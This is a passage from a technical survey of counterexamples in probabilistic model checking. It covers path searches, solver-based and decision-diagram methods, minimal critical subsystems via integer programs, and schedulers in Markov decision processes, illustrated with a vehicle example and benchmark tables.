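| Crowds 5-6 | 18,817 | 0.25 | 0.426 | 14 s | over 2 h | 194 s |
| Crowds 8-15 | 50.4 million | 0.20 | 0.851 | 34 s | over 2 h | 238 s |
| Crowds 10-20 | 4.2 billion | 0.40 | 0.931 | over 2 h | over 2 h | over 2 h |
| Contract 5-2 | 33,790 | 0.50 | 0.516 | 1,061 s | 35 s | 99 s |
| Contract 5-8 | 156,670 | 0.50 | 0.516 | 5,364 s | 163 s | 622 s |
| Leader 4-8 | 12,302 | 0.50 | 1 | 24 s | 19 s | 52 s |

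XBF expanded only 11,390 of the 50 million states in the Crowds model. On the much smaller contract-signing models, it expanded nearly half of all states and was far slower than Eppstein's algorithm. The difference probably comes largely from the bounds. A counterexample for Crowds 8-15 needs less than a quarter of the total failure probability, but one for contract signing needs 97 percent. When a search must collect nearly all of the failure probability, starting with a small part of the model reduces the work very little. On leader election, all three algorithms expanded every state.

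Jansen and colleagues gave DiPro no heuristics, because the other tools in the comparison had no knowledge of the models either. The times therefore show the benefit of exploring on the fly, but not the benefit of a good heuristic.

On-the-fly search can also do more work than it saves. In *Generation of Counterexamples for Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Aljazzar and Leue ran K* directly on models with choices, without first computing a worst-case scheduler. On Zeroconf, a protocol by which devices pick their own network addresses, this roughly halved memory use in most cases. But in the largest version, K* explored 379,791 states, while the chain induced by a worst-case scheduler had only 13,053 reachable states. To cover 60 percent of the failure probability, K* produced 68,202 paths, of which only 349 could be used together under one scheduler. For 80 percent, it had found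 no counterexample after 40 hours. On a file-transfer protocol with few real choices, the direct search usually used the least time and memory of the methods compared.

### Asking a solver for a path

Bounded model checking replaces graph search with a logical formula. Wimmer, Braitling and Becker adapted it to Markov chains in 2009. They encode each state as a string of bits and ask a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for true/false values that make a formula true, for a failure path with exactly k steps:

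init(v₀) ∧ trans(v₀, v₁) ∧ … ∧ trans(vₖ₋₁, vₖ) ∧ target(vₖ).

Each vᵢ stands for the bits of the i-th state. The formula requires the first state to be initial, each step to be a transition of positive probability, and the last state to be bad, so any solution describes an evidence.

To get a different path, the program adds a clause requiring at least one bit to differ from the solution just found. Each of the vehicle's five states is encoded in three bits, so a two-step path, which has three states, takes nine bits. The solver may return either the ramp path or the short ice path first, and the new clause makes it return the other next. After that, the formula has no solution. If the total probability of the paths found were still too low, the program would raise k to 3 and find the path that waits once on the ice. When a path contains a loop, the program can immediately count the longer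 paths that repeat the loop, but it must then exclude them when k reaches their length.

This method finds the shortest paths first and ignores their probabilities. In 2011 Braitling and colleagues therefore switched to solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which also handle arithmetic. Their formula includes the logarithm of each transition probability and requires the sum to be at least log δ. With δ = 0.12, only the ramp path qualifies. Lowering δ step by step finds more likely paths first, but only among paths of the permitted length. The same technique can limit other quantities, such as the energy used along a path.

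The solver's memory fills up because it stores a clause for every path found, plus the clauses it derives itself. In tests by Jansen and colleagues, the original SAT method refuted the bound for contract 5-2 with 513 paths in 23 seconds, much faster than XBF. On Crowds 5-6, it had found 127,096 paths after two hours, with a total probability of only 0.17.

### Searching on decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram stores a set of states as a graph of yes/no questions about their bits and keeps only one copy of identical parts. A variant with numbers at its leaves stores the transition probabilities. Models with a regular structure often shrink by several orders of magnitude, although the diagram's size depends on the order of the questions.

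Günther, Schuster and Siegle use "flooding Dijkstra", which updates the successors of all recently improved states together. A diagram represents whole sets of states, and processing one state at a time would waste this advantage. In the vehicle example, the first round assigns 0.5 to ice, 0.3 to ramp and 0.2 to done. The second round assigns 0.15 to crash, the higher of its two possible values, 0.10 and 0.15.

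To find the second-best path, the method makes two copies of the chain. Transitions on the path already found stay inside the first copy, and all others lead into the second. Only the second copy's bad states count as targets, so a path must leave the known one to reach a target. Each further path doubles the graph again. On Crowds 5-6, the method found 985 paths in two hours, with a total probability of 0.14.

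Jansen and colleagues avoid the repeated doubling by starting from the original chain each time and requiring the next path to leave the subsystem collected so far. They also add all best paths of equal length and probability in one step. This reduced the time for Crowds 5-6 to 3.4 seconds, and the version with 4.2 billion states took 43 seconds and 178 MB. A related method, which searches for likely detours out of the subsystem and back, handled a Crowds model with 10¹⁶ states in about 50 minutes. It returned a subsystem of 76,007 states with probability 0.208, above the bound of 0.20. PRISM had failed to compute the true probability within two hours, so the lower bound from the subsystem was the only proof of the violation.

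One test failed because the search aimed for a small subsystem. On an election among eight processes, it found a subsystem with probability 0.76 after about two seconds, against a bound of 0.50. Because this exceeded the bound by so much, the program discarded the subsystem, began adding paths one at a time, and ran out of time.

### Learning where to explore

*Verification of Markov Decision Processes Using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) uses simulated runs to choose which part of a model to explore. The method keeps a lower and an upper bound on the failure probability of every visited state, starting at 0 and 1. At each step of a run, it picks the action with the highest upper bound and samples the next state. After the run, it works backwards through the visited states, recomputing both bounds from those of their successors. Runs therefore concentrate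 on actions that may still be the most dangerous.

If four runs of the vehicle all go from start to ice to crash, the lower bound for start rises from 0.10 to 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875. The last value exceeds the limit of 0.18, which shows that the limit is violated. Upper bounds, however, can remain at 1 if a scheduler can stay in a group of states forever, because each state's bound can then be derived from the others, much as the equation p(done) = p(done) allows any value. The method therefore detects such groups and merges each into a single state. Without this step it might never confirm that a limit holds, but its refutations would still be sound.

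### When a heuristic stops helping

| Method | Held in memory | Order of paths | Result on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBF | explored states and transitions | none | a subgraph that breaks the bound |
| K* | explored states and detours | likeliest first, if the estimate is safe | a smallest path set, for a Markov chain |
| SAT | formula, one clause per path | shortest first | a path set |
| SMT | formula, one clause per path | likeliest first, within a length limit | a path set |
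| Decision diagrams | whole model, compressed | likeliest first | a path set or subsystem |
| Partial exploration | visited states with two bounds each | none | a lower and an upper bound |

An estimate of 1 for every state is safe but doesn't guide the search. If the most likely failure path has probability one in a million, the search first expands every state it can reach by a more likely path, and there can be nearly a million such states at each depth. A good estimate therefore matters most when failures are rare.

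Guidance also takes time, so it speeds up the search only if it eliminates enough paths. Jansen and colleagues tested a rule that steers a SAT solver towards likely transitions by looking up to three steps ahead. On Crowds 5-6, it reduced the search from 1,973 paths to 1,600 and the time from 588 to 434 seconds. In the election among four processes, all successful first rounds are equally likely, so the rule reduced the search only from 2,094 paths to 2,093, and the time rose from 1,663 to 4,093 seconds.

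## Critical subsystems of a Markov chain

XBF and the searches on decision diagrams can return part of the model instead of a list of paths. A part that violates the bound by itself is a critical subsystem. It never has more states than the model, no matter how many paths a path set would need.

### Cutting a part out of a chain

To form a subsystem, we keep the initial state, any selection of the other states, and any selection of the transitions between them. Every transition we keep has its original probability. Formally, a chain M′ with states S′ is a subsystem of M if S′ is a subset of M's states that contains the initial state and, for all s and s′ in S′,

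P′(s, s′) = P(s, s′) or P′(s, s′) = 0.

The probabilities out of a state may now add up to less than 1. The remaining probability leads to an extra safe state that the chain never leaves. Ábrahám and colleagues usually omit this state, which does not change the probability of reaching a bad state. A subsystem is critical for the requirement "at most λ" if the probability of reaching a bad state inside it is greater than λ. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, call this a witnessing subsystem because it also proves a lower bound on a probability.

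In the vehicle example, a subsystem without start or crash is of no use, and the done state contributes nothing. That leaves four candidates if we keep all transitions between the chosen states:

| Kept besides start and crash | Crash probability | Above 0.18? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | no |
| ramp | 0.15 | no |
| ice | 0.20 | yes |
| ice and ramp | 0.35 | yes |

We must not scale up the kept probabilities so that each state's probabilities add up to 1 again. If we did this after keeping only start, ice and crash, the vehicle would always drive onto the ice and eventually crash with probability 1, so we could conclude nothing about the original chain from this result.

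### Why a subsystem never overstates the risk

A subsystem fails with at most the probability of the full chain, for the same reason as the explored fragment in a directed search: each of its evidences is also an evidence of the full chain, with the same probability. Leaving out the other evidences can only lower the total:

Pr(M′ reaches a bad state) ≤ Pr(M reaches a bad state).

Funke and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for MDPs, for both the maximum and the minimum probability over all schedulers.

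The argument works for every chain that contains the kept transitions with unchanged probabilities. As Jansen and colleagues put it, a critical subsystem exceeds the bound whatever happens outside it. In the vehicle example, the kept transitions are start to ice (0.5), ice to ice (0.5) and ice to crash (0.2). An engineer may redesign the ramp, add new roads, or send the vehicle somewhere else after it leaves the ice, but the crash probability is at least 0.20 as long as these three probabilities stay the same.

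Any successful repair must therefore change a transition inside the critical subsystem, but such a change may not be enough. If better tyres reduce the probability of crashing on the ice from 0.4 to 0.3, the subsystem's total crash probability falls to 0.15 and it is no longer critical, but the full chain still crashes with probability 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30.

### The same violation as paths and as a subsystem

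For the bound of 0.18, the smallest path set consists of the ramp path and the shortest ice path. The smallest critical subsystem consists of the states start, ice and crash, and it reaches crash with probability 0.20. It omits the ramp path, which is the strongest evidence, so four of its paths are needed to exceed the bound, and they total 0.1875. Minimizing the number of paths therefore selects one path from each hazard, while minimizing the number of states selects the ice, because the loop adds infinitely many paths without adding states.

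The states and transitions on the paths of a path set form a critical subsystem. Conversely, the evidences inside a critical subsystem form a counterexample, and for an "at most" bound finitely many of them are enough. Conversion does not preserve minimality, though. The two paths of the smallest path set together cover start, ice, ramp and crash, which is one state more than a critical subsystem needs.

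A critical subsystem can be much smaller than a set of paths that refutes the same bound. For the machine that fails once in a hundred rounds, refuting a bound of 0.9999 takes 917 paths, but the critical subsystem has only two states, one for working and one for failure. For the chain of twenty forks, refuting a bound of 0.5 takes at least 524,289 paths, but the chain has only 61 states. The critical subsystem here is the entire chain, because removing the left or right branch at a single fork halves the failure probability to exactly 0.5, which no longer exceeds the bound. It is therefore a compact proof of the violation, but it doesn't narrow the search for the cause.

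A subsystem is also harder to check than a path set, because computing the probability inside a subsystem with loops requires solving a system of equations. Funke and colleagues point out that verifying this probability is as hard as verifying that of the original model.

### Fewest states, fewest transitions, highest probability

A critical subsystem is state-minimal if no other has fewer states, and transition-minimal if no other has fewer transitions. Ábrahám and colleagues call a minimal critical subsystem "smallest" if it has the highest failure probability among the minimal ones.

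These definitions can select different parts of a model. If the bound for the vehicle were 0.14, the ice and the ramp would each suffice to exceed it, and both subsystems would have three states. The ramp subsystem would be transition-minimal, since it has two transitions (not counting the loop at crash) and the ice subsystem has three. But the ice subsystem would be the smallest in the sense of Ábrahám and colleagues, because its probability is 0.20 and the ramp subsystem's is 0.15. Most of the literature counts states. Funke and colleagues show that this loses little generality, since finding the fewest transitions reduces to finding the fewest states in a moderately larger model.

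A program can remove superfluous states by deleting them one at a time, recomputing the failure probability after each deletion, and restoring the state if the probability no longer exceeds the bound. One pass over all states is enough because, by monotonicity, a state that is indispensable now remains so after other states are deleted. But the result depends on the order of deletion. For example, a system might fail through a single intermediate state or, with the same probability, through a chain of ten others, with either route alone enough to exceed the bound. If the program deletes the single state first, it ends up keeping the ten. Finding the fewest states requires comparing combinations of states.

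### Choosing the states with an integer program

*Minimal Critical Subsystems for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues, 2012) introduced the first exact methods for this problem. The more successful one uses a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

A preliminary search removes every state that the chain can't reach or from which it can't reach a bad state. Each remaining state s gets two variables. The variable x(s) is 1 if the subsystem contains s and 0 otherwise, and p(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability of failure from s inside the subsystem. The program reads:

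1. Minimize Σ x(s) − ½ · p(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state.
2. p(s₀) > λ. The subsystem has to break the bound.
3. p(s) = x(s) for every bad state s. A bad state counts as a failure only if the subsystem contains it.
4. p(s) ≤ x(s) for every other state. A state outside the subsystem contributes nothing.
5. p(s) ≤ Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′) for every other state. No state can have a higher failure probability than its successors provide.

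For the vehicle, this gives:

```
minimize    x(start) + x(ice) + x(ramp) + x(crash) − 0.5·p(start)

subject to  p(start) > 0.18
            p(crash) = x(crash)
            p(start) ≤ x(start)    p(start) ≤ 0.5·p(ice) + 0.3·p(ramp)
            p(ice)   ≤ x(ice)      p(ice)   ≤ 0.5·p(ice) + 0.2·p(crash)
            p(ramp)  ≤ x(ramp)     p(ramp)  ≤ 0.5·p(crash)
```

Since p(start) must be positive, x(start) has to be 1. Without the crash state, all the other probabilities would be 0, so x(crash) must also be 1. The last column then limits p(ice) to 0.4 and p(ramp) to 0.5. If x(ice) were 0, p(start) could be at most 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is too low, so every critical subsystem contains the ice state. With x(ice) = 1 and x(ramp) = 0, p(start) can rise to 0.20, and all constraints hold. The objective is then 3 − 0.10 = 2.90. Adding the ramp state would raise it to 4 − 0.175 = 3.825, so the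 solver leaves that state out.

States like done must be removed before the program is solved. If done stayed in the program, its constraint would be p(done) ≤ p(done), which allows p(done) = 1. The solver could then choose only start and done, set p(start) to 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, and report a two-state "critical subsystem" in which nothing ever crashes. The model checker's equations would have the same problem without the clause p(s) = 0 for such states.

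The term −½ · p(s₀) makes the solver return the true probability for p(s₀) and, among several minimal subsystems, select one with the highest probability. Without it, the solver could return any value between the bound and the true probability, because constraint 5 is an inequality. Wimmer and colleagues chose a factor below 1 so that the solver would not add a state merely to raise p(s₀) to 1. In exact arithmetic, a factor of 1 would also be safe, because p(s₀) is already above 0 and can't rise by a full unit, but the lower factor leaves a margin for rounding errors.

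For MDPs, the program gets further binary variables that select an action in each state.

### Why the logical version was slower

Wimmer and colleagues also wrote the problem as a formula for an SMT solver. The formula has the same variables, but each state that isn't bad gets an explicit alternative:

either x(s) = 0 and p(s) = 0, or x(s) = 1 and p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′).

This is closer to the definition, and p(s₀) is automatically the exact probability. But most SMT solvers of the time could not minimize, so the program used a binary search on the number of states. For the vehicle's four relevant states, it first searches for a critical subsystem with at most two states and finds none, then searches for one with three and finds it.

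This is slow because fixing one of the alternatives determines little about the others, so the solver has to try many combinations. In *Minimal Counterexamples for Linear-Time Probabilistic Verification*, Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2014) tested both versions on a Crowds model with 396 states. The SMT solver Z3 took 8,526 seconds to find the minimal subsystem of 39 states, and the MILP solver Gurobi took 0.09 seconds.

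MILP solvers have an advantage here because they can temporarily drop the whole-number requirement. If each x(s) may be any number between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which they solve quickly. For the vehicle, the minimum sum of the x(s) is then about 1.16. No subsystem can have fewer states than this minimum, so at least two states are necessary. The solver then fixes one variable, say x(ice), to 0 and to 1 in turn. With x(ice) = 0, the linear program has no solution, so the solver discards half of all combinations at once. It also discards any branch whose lower bound is no better than the best subsystem found so far.

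### Constraints that only save time

The MILP is correct as it stands, but the relaxed solution can be far from any real subsystem. Wimmer and colleagues therefore added constraints that every minimal subsystem satisfies anyway:

- Forward and backward cuts require every kept state to have a kept successor, unless it is bad, and a kept predecessor, unless it is the initial state. A state's loop to itself doesn't count.
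- Component cuts apply to groups of states that can all reach one another. To keep any state of such a group, the solver must also keep a state through which paths enter the group and a state to which they leave it.
- Reachability cuts require a complete route from the initial state to each kept state, or from each kept state to a bad state. Each state gets a number, and each kept state must have a chosen transition from a kept state with a lower number. An isolated loop can't satisfy this, because the numbers can't increase all the way round.

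For the vehicle, the backward cuts include x(ice) ≤ x(start) and x(crash) ≤ x(ice) + x(ramp), both of which the relaxed solution above violates. With forward and backward cuts, the value of the relaxed solution rises from 1.16 to 1.29. Both values round up to two states, so the cuts make no difference in this small example, but in a large model a tighter bound can eliminate many branches.

The 2012 experiments used a bound of 0.09 for Crowds and 0.5 for leader election, with a limit of two hours. The times for the MILP solver Cplex are totals over 16 parallel threads:

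| Model | States | Minimal subsystem | Z3 | Cplex | Cplex, best cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds 3-3 | 396 | 37 | 5,616 s | 0.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Crowds 5-6 | 18,817 | 72 | over 2 h | 302 s | 100 s |
| Crowds 5-8 | 68,740 | 72 | over 2 h | over 2 h | 1,001 s |
| Leader 4-3 | 256 | 132 | over 2 h | 22 s | 0.5 s |
| Leader 4-5 | 1,889 | 946 | over 2 h | over 2 h | 4 s |

The times in the last column are somewhat optimistic, because Wimmer and colleagues tried every combination of cuts on each model and reported the best. No combination was best for every model, and they suggest running the combinations in parallel. On Leader 4-5, the reachability cuts reduced the time from more than two hours to a few seconds. On Crowds 5-6, the backward version of the same cuts increased the time from 302 to 4,044 seconds. Reachability cuts need an additional binary variable for every transition, which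 can add more time than the cuts save. The simple backward cuts were a safer choice and reduced the time for Crowds 5-6 to about a third.

Subsystem size also differs by model. Crowds 5-8 has almost four times as many states as Crowds 5-6, but the minimal subsystem has 72 states in both, presumably because the first few sessions produce enough risk to exceed a bound of 0.09. In leader election, exceeding a bound of 0.5 always takes about half of the model's states, because all assignments of identities are equally likely and each leads through its own states. An engineer would learn much more from the 72 states in Crowds than from the 946 in leader election.

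### The problem is hard even without loops

When Wimmer and colleagues published these methods, researchers knew that finding a minimal critical subsystem is NP-complete for MDPs, but not whether this also holds for Markov chains. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds them quickly for every input. Funke and colleagues settled the question in 2019 by proving that deciding whether a chain has a witnessing subsystem with at most a given number of states is NP-complete, even if the chain has no loops apart from those at its final states.

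A proposed subsystem is easy to check by computing its probability. Funke and colleagues show that finding one is hard by translating the clique problem into this task. The clique problem, which is NP-complete, is to decide whether a graph contains k nodes that are all connected to one another. The translated chain has a state for each node and each edge of the graph. It moves from the initial state to a node, then to an edge that touches the node, and then to the goal.

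For k of at least 3, one choice of probabilities that works is 1/n for each move to a node and 1/n for each move from a node to an edge, where n is the number of nodes. The remaining probability leads to the safe state. Each pair of a node and an edge touching it then adds 1/n² to the total if both are in the subsystem. An edge state therefore contributes twice only if the subsystem contains both of its end nodes.

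Suppose a subsystem may contain the initial state, the goal, and k + k(k−1)/2 further states, and must reach the goal with probability at least k(k−1)/n². It can do so only if the further states are k nodes and k(k−1)/2 edges between those nodes, which together form a clique. For example, in a graph with five nodes, a triangle has three nodes and three edges. Each edge counts twice, so the probability is 6/25 = 0.24. If the graph has no triangle, every subsystem of that size stays below 0.24. A fast algorithm for finding minimal subsystems would therefore also find cliques fast.

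The difficulty comes from sharing. Whether an edge state is worth its place depends on which node states the subsystem contains, and vice versa. In a chain shaped like a tree, no two branches share a state, and Funke and colleagues give a polynomial algorithm. It first transforms the tree so that each state has at most two successors. Then it works from the leaves up to the root and records, for each state s and each size k, the highest failure probability that a subsystem with k states below and including s can achieve. For a state with successors l and r, this is

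best(s, k) = max over i + j = k − 1 of [ P(s, l) · best(l, i) + P(s, r) · best(r, j) ].

The minimal size is the smallest k for which the value at the root is high enough.

Few real models are trees, but many are close to being trees. In *Witnessing Subsystems for Probabilistic Systems with Low Tree Width*, Jantsch, Piribauer and Baier (2021) ask whether efficient algorithms exist for these models, partly because the control-flow graphs of Java and C programs, under certain syntactic restrictions, have bounded tree width, a standard measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. They use a stricter measure, which involves dividing the graph into blocks arranged as a tree and limiting the size of the blocks. They show that the problem remains NP-hard even if the blocks have bounded size.

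### Growing a subsystem from likely paths

Heuristic methods give up the guarantee of minimality to save time. The tool COMICS, which Jansen, Ábrahám and colleagues (2012), in *The COMICS Tool*, describe, builds a critical subsystem by adding likely paths until the failure probability inside it exceeds the bound. It offers two ways of choosing the next path:

- Global search takes the next most probable path from the initial state to a bad state and adds its states and transitions.
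- Local search starts from an existing subsystem and adds the most probable path fragment that extends it.

After each addition, COMICS computes the probability of the whole subsystem, including all repetitions of its loops. A subsystem therefore usually needs far fewer paths than a path set. In an example from Jansen and colleagues, the three most probable paths have probabilities 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.05. For a bound of 0.32, a path set would need all three, because the first two total only 0.3125. The first two are enough for a subsystem, which has probability 1/3 because the second path contains a loop.

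For the vehicle, neither search finds the minimal subsystem. Both begin with the most probable path, which crosses the ramp and gives a probability of 0.15. Global search then adds the shortest ice path, and local search adds the same detour from start over ice to crash. Both end with all four relevant states and a probability of 0.35. Neither search removes the ramp, although it is superfluous once the subsystem includes the ice.

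In the tool's own tests, local search usually found smaller subsystems but took longer. On a Crowds model with 18,817 states and a bound of 0.25, global search found a subsystem of 2,036 states in 0.4 seconds, while local search found one of 943 states in 6 seconds. But on a version with 485,941 states and a bound of 0.4, global search was faster (16 seconds against 41 minutes) and found a smaller subsystem (5,248 states against 6,368). A likely fragment that starts in a rarely reached state adds states but little probability, which may explain local search's worse result here.

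The 2014 experiments of Wimmer and colleagues show how far such heuristics are from the optimum. Each entry gives the number of states in the subsystem and the running time, with a limit of one hour. The MILP column uses the best combination of cuts, and the file-transfer model is a protocol that resends lost pieces of a file a limited number of times:

| Model | Bound | MILP | COMICS global | COMICS local | XBF |
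|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds 5-8 | 0.1 | 83 (178 s) | 143 (0.2 s) | 89 (2.6 s) | 117 (1.3 s) |
| Crowds 12-6 | 0.1 | 270 (1 h, not proved minimal) | 591 (4 s) | over 1 h | 1,260 (10 s) |
| File transfer | 0.00001 | 3,263 (19 s) | 9,140 (0.7 s) | 15,713 (138 s) | 15,875 (89 s) |
| Leader 4-8 | 0.5 | 6,149 (4 s) | 6,160 (0.3 s) | 6,426 (14 s) | 6,221 (28 s) |

No heuristic found a minimal subsystem on any of the models, and none was consistently the best. Wimmer and colleagues write that heuristic subsystems can be up to two orders of magnitude too large, but the worst in this comparison was about eight times the minimum, when K* returned a subsystem of 670 states for Crowds 5-8. The choice of method hardly matters on leader election, where any half of the assignments is enough.

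Whether the exact method finishes in time depends on more than the number of states. It solved a leader election model with 458,847 states in under nine minutes, but several Crowds and MDP models exceeded the time limit, including an MDP with only 364 states. A run that times out can still give a usable result. For Crowds 12-6, the solver had found a critical subsystem of 270 states after an hour and proved that none has fewer than 249. A heuristic that grows its subsystem until it breaks the bound has no critical subsystem to return if stopped early, and its work increases with the bound. Wimmer and colleagues suggest giving a heuristic result to the MILP solver as a starting point, so that it can discard worse branches sooner. Funke and colleagues propose a heuristic based on ordinary linear programs, whose running time did not depend on the bound in their tests.

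Neither COMICS nor the MILP, which needs at least one binary variable per state, can handle models that are too large to store state by state. The searches on decision diagrams from the previous section are symbolic versions of the two COMICS modes. Global search corresponds to the version that looks for complete paths, and local search to the one that looks for detours out of the subsystem and back, which Jansen and colleagues call fragment search. Both symbolic versions store the growing subsystem as a decision diagram, so they never list its states one by one. According to Jansen and colleagues, fragment search scales as well as the improved global search and typically yields smaller subsystems.

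## Decision processes, where a counterexample includes a scheduler

So far the vehicle has had no choices. Suppose the driver can now pick one of two actions in the start state. The action "fast" has the old probabilities, and "careful" avoids the ramp and usually the ice:

| Action in start | Next state and probability | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| fast | ice 0.5, ramp 0.3, done 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
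| careful | ice 0.2, done 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |

All other states behave as before. The model is now an MDP, and its crash probability depends on the scheduler. The probability is 0.35 if the driver goes fast, 0.08 if the driver is careful, and 0.215 if the driver tosses a fair coin to choose between the two.

### What a bound over all schedulers means

An upper bound has to hold under every scheduler, so one scheduler that breaks it is enough to refute it. The MDP violates the limit of 0.18 because the fast driver exceeds it, even though the careful driver doesn't. Ábrahám and colleagues therefore define a counterexample for an MDP as a scheduler together with a set of evidences in its induced chain whose total probability exceeds the bound. For the vehicle, one counterexample is the action "fast" with the ramp path and the shortest ice path, whose probabilities total 0.25.

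A counterexample must include the scheduler as well as the paths, because a list of states has no definite probability until a scheduler chooses the actions. For example, the sequence start, ice, crash has probability 0.10 under "fast" and 0.04 under "careful".

A counterexample can use any scheduler that exceeds the bound, including a randomized one. A driver who picks "fast" with probability q crashes with probability 0.08 + 0.27q, which exceeds 0.18 when q is above about 0.37, so a driver who chooses by tossing a coin also refutes the bound. The crash probability is highest at q = 1, so randomizing can't raise it above that of the best single action here. Most methods consider only deterministic schedulers.

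How the engineer should respond to the violation depends on where the choice comes from. *Model Checking Linear-Time Properties of Probabilistic Systems* lists several sources: the order in which concurrent processes take their steps, abstraction (which may replace a data-dependent branch with a free choice), and an unpredictable environment such as a human user. If a human driver decides, the designers have to allow for fast driving and make the ice safer. If the designers control the choice, they can forbid "fast" and leave the roads unchanged. If the choice exists only because of an abstraction, the refuting scheduler may not correspond to anything in the real system.

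### Fixing the worst scheduler first

The simplest way to get a counterexample is to find a scheduler that maximizes the crash probability, build its induced chain, and apply any of the methods for chains. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* uses this approach. The approach is sound because some deterministic, memoryless scheduler always attains the maximum probability of reaching a set of states, so if the MDP violates the bound, this scheduler does too.

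One way to find the scheduler is policy iteration. The program starts with an arbitrary scheduler and solves the equations of its chain. It then uses the resulting values to switch to better actions where there are any, and repeats until nothing improves. For the vehicle, it might begin with "careful" and get p(ice) = 0.4, p(ramp) = 0.5 and p(start) = 0.08. With these values "fast" gives 0.35, so the program switches, after which no switch helps.

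The result is always a counterexample, but not always the smallest one. Suppose the driver has a third action, "tunnel", which leads straight to a crash with probability 0.19 and otherwise to the done state. "Fast" is still the worst choice, and the smallest critical subsystem of its chain still has three states: start, ice and crash. Under "tunnel", start and crash alone give a crash probability of 0.19, which is enough to violate the bound. A program restricted to "fast" can't find this two-state subsystem. The difference in size can be arbitrarily large. If a hundred states in a row lay between the start and every crash under "fast", the program would return more than a hundred states where two suffice.

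The same example applies to path sets, since a single tunnel path breaks the bound, whereas "fast" needs two. Aljazzar and Leue describe the path sets they obtain from a maximizing scheduler as optimal, but they are optimal only within that scheduler's chain.

### Choosing the scheduler and the subsystem together

Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues extended their integer program for Markov chains so that the solver chooses the actions and the states together. This avoids trying every scheduler in turn, which is infeasible because a model with two actions in each of 100 states has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic memoryless schedulers.

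In addition to x(s) and p(s), the program has a variable for each action in each state, which is 1 if the scheduler takes that action and 0 otherwise. Exactly one action variable must be 1 in every kept state that isn't bad, and none in a state outside the subsystem. For the vehicle with its three actions, the new constraints concern only the start state:

```
minimize    x(start) + x(ice) + x(ramp) + x(crash) − 0.5·p(start)

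subject to  a(fast) + a(careful) + a(tunnel) = x(start)
            p(start) ≤ 1 − a(fast)    + 0.5·p(ice) + 0.3·p(ramp)
            p(start) ≤ 1 − a(careful) + 0.2·p(ice)
            p(start) ≤ 1 − a(tunnel)  + 0.19·p(crash)
            (other constraints as for the chain)
```

The terms 1 − a(…) switch constraints on and off. If the scheduler takes "tunnel", then 1 − a(tunnel) is 0, and the last line limits p(start) to 0.19. The other two lines then have a 1 on the right-hand side, so they permit any probability. With "careful", p(start) can't exceed 0.08, which is too low. "Fast" with the ice gives the objective 3 − 0.10 = 2.90, and "tunnel" gives 2 − 0.095 = 1.905, so the solver returns "tunnel".

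These switches make the problem harder for the solver. For the original vehicle, the state variables in the relaxed program, which allows fractions, had to add up to at least about 1.16. In the new program, the solver can set x(start) and a(fast) to just over 0.18 and everything else to 0. The constraint for "fast" then permits p(start) to be as high as 0.82, even though the crash state isn't in the subsystem. The relaxed minimum drops to 0.18, which is too low to help the solver discard many branches. This may partly explain why the 364-state MDP in the earlier tests exceeded the time limit.

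### Problematic states

Now let the driver also "wait", an action that stays in start with probability 1. Its constraint reads

p(start) ≤ 1 − a(wait) + p(start).

If a(wait) is 1, this constraint reduces to p(start) ≤ p(start). The solver can then keep only the start state, set p(start) to 1, and wrongly report a one-state subsystem as critical, although the vehicle never moves in it. Ábrahám and colleagues use the same kind of loop to illustrate this problem.

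The done state caused a similar error in chains, and removing it fixed the error. Here the start state has to stay in the model because it can reach a crash under "fast", even though it can't under "wait". Ábrahám and colleagues call a state problematic if there is a scheduler under which it never reaches the target. An action is problematic if all its possible successors are problematic states.

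Their remedy requires the solver to prove that the target is reachable. Each problematic state, and each of its successors, gets a number r(s). If the scheduler takes a problematic action in a state, the solver must mark at least one of that action's transitions, and a marked transition must lead to a kept state with a higher number. For "wait", the only candidate leads from start to start, which would require r(start) < r(start). Longer loops fail in the same way. If waiting alternated between start and a parking space, the numbers would have to rise in both directions. A path of marked transitions therefore leaves the problematic part after finitely many steps.

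Actions with at least one unproblematic successor need no such constraint. A false probability can remain only in a group of states that contains no target and that the chosen actions never leave. An unproblematic state can't belong to such a group, because every scheduler has some chance of reaching the target from such a state.

Funke and colleagues avoid these constraints by requiring that, under every scheduler, one of two final states, goal or fail, can be reached from every other state. If a model doesn't meet this condition, a standard procedure takes each group of states in which a scheduler could stay forever and merges it into a single state. The drawback is that the size of a minimal subsystem is then measured in states of the merged model.

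The "wait" action can also make the simpler procedure fail. The maximum crash probability from start is 0.35, and waiting once before driving fast doesn't change it, so "wait" and "fast" both attain the maximum in the equations. A program that picks any action attaining the maximum could choose "wait" forever and produce an induced chain that never crashes.

### Paths that no single scheduler can produce

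Both procedures need the complete MDP in memory. Aljazzar and Leue's direct K* search avoids this, but it returns the most likely paths under any choice of actions, and their probabilities can't simply be added.

A driver has to choose one action at the start, so the probabilities of paths under different actions cannot simply be added. The ramp path under "fast" has probability 0.15, and the shortest ice path under "careful" has probability 0.04. Their sum is 0.19, just above the bound of 0.18. But a driver who chooses "fast" with probability q takes one of these two paths with probability 0.15q + 0.04(1 − q), which is at most 0.15. Adding up all crash paths of both actions would give 0.43 and wrongly refute a bound of 0.40 that every scheduler meets.

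Aljazzar and Leue call a set of paths compatible if one deterministic scheduler permits all of them. Two paths that agree up to some state are incompatible if they then take different actions, but compatible if they take the same action and reach different successors. Only the first difference matters, because the paths have different histories after it and the scheduler may choose a different action for each.

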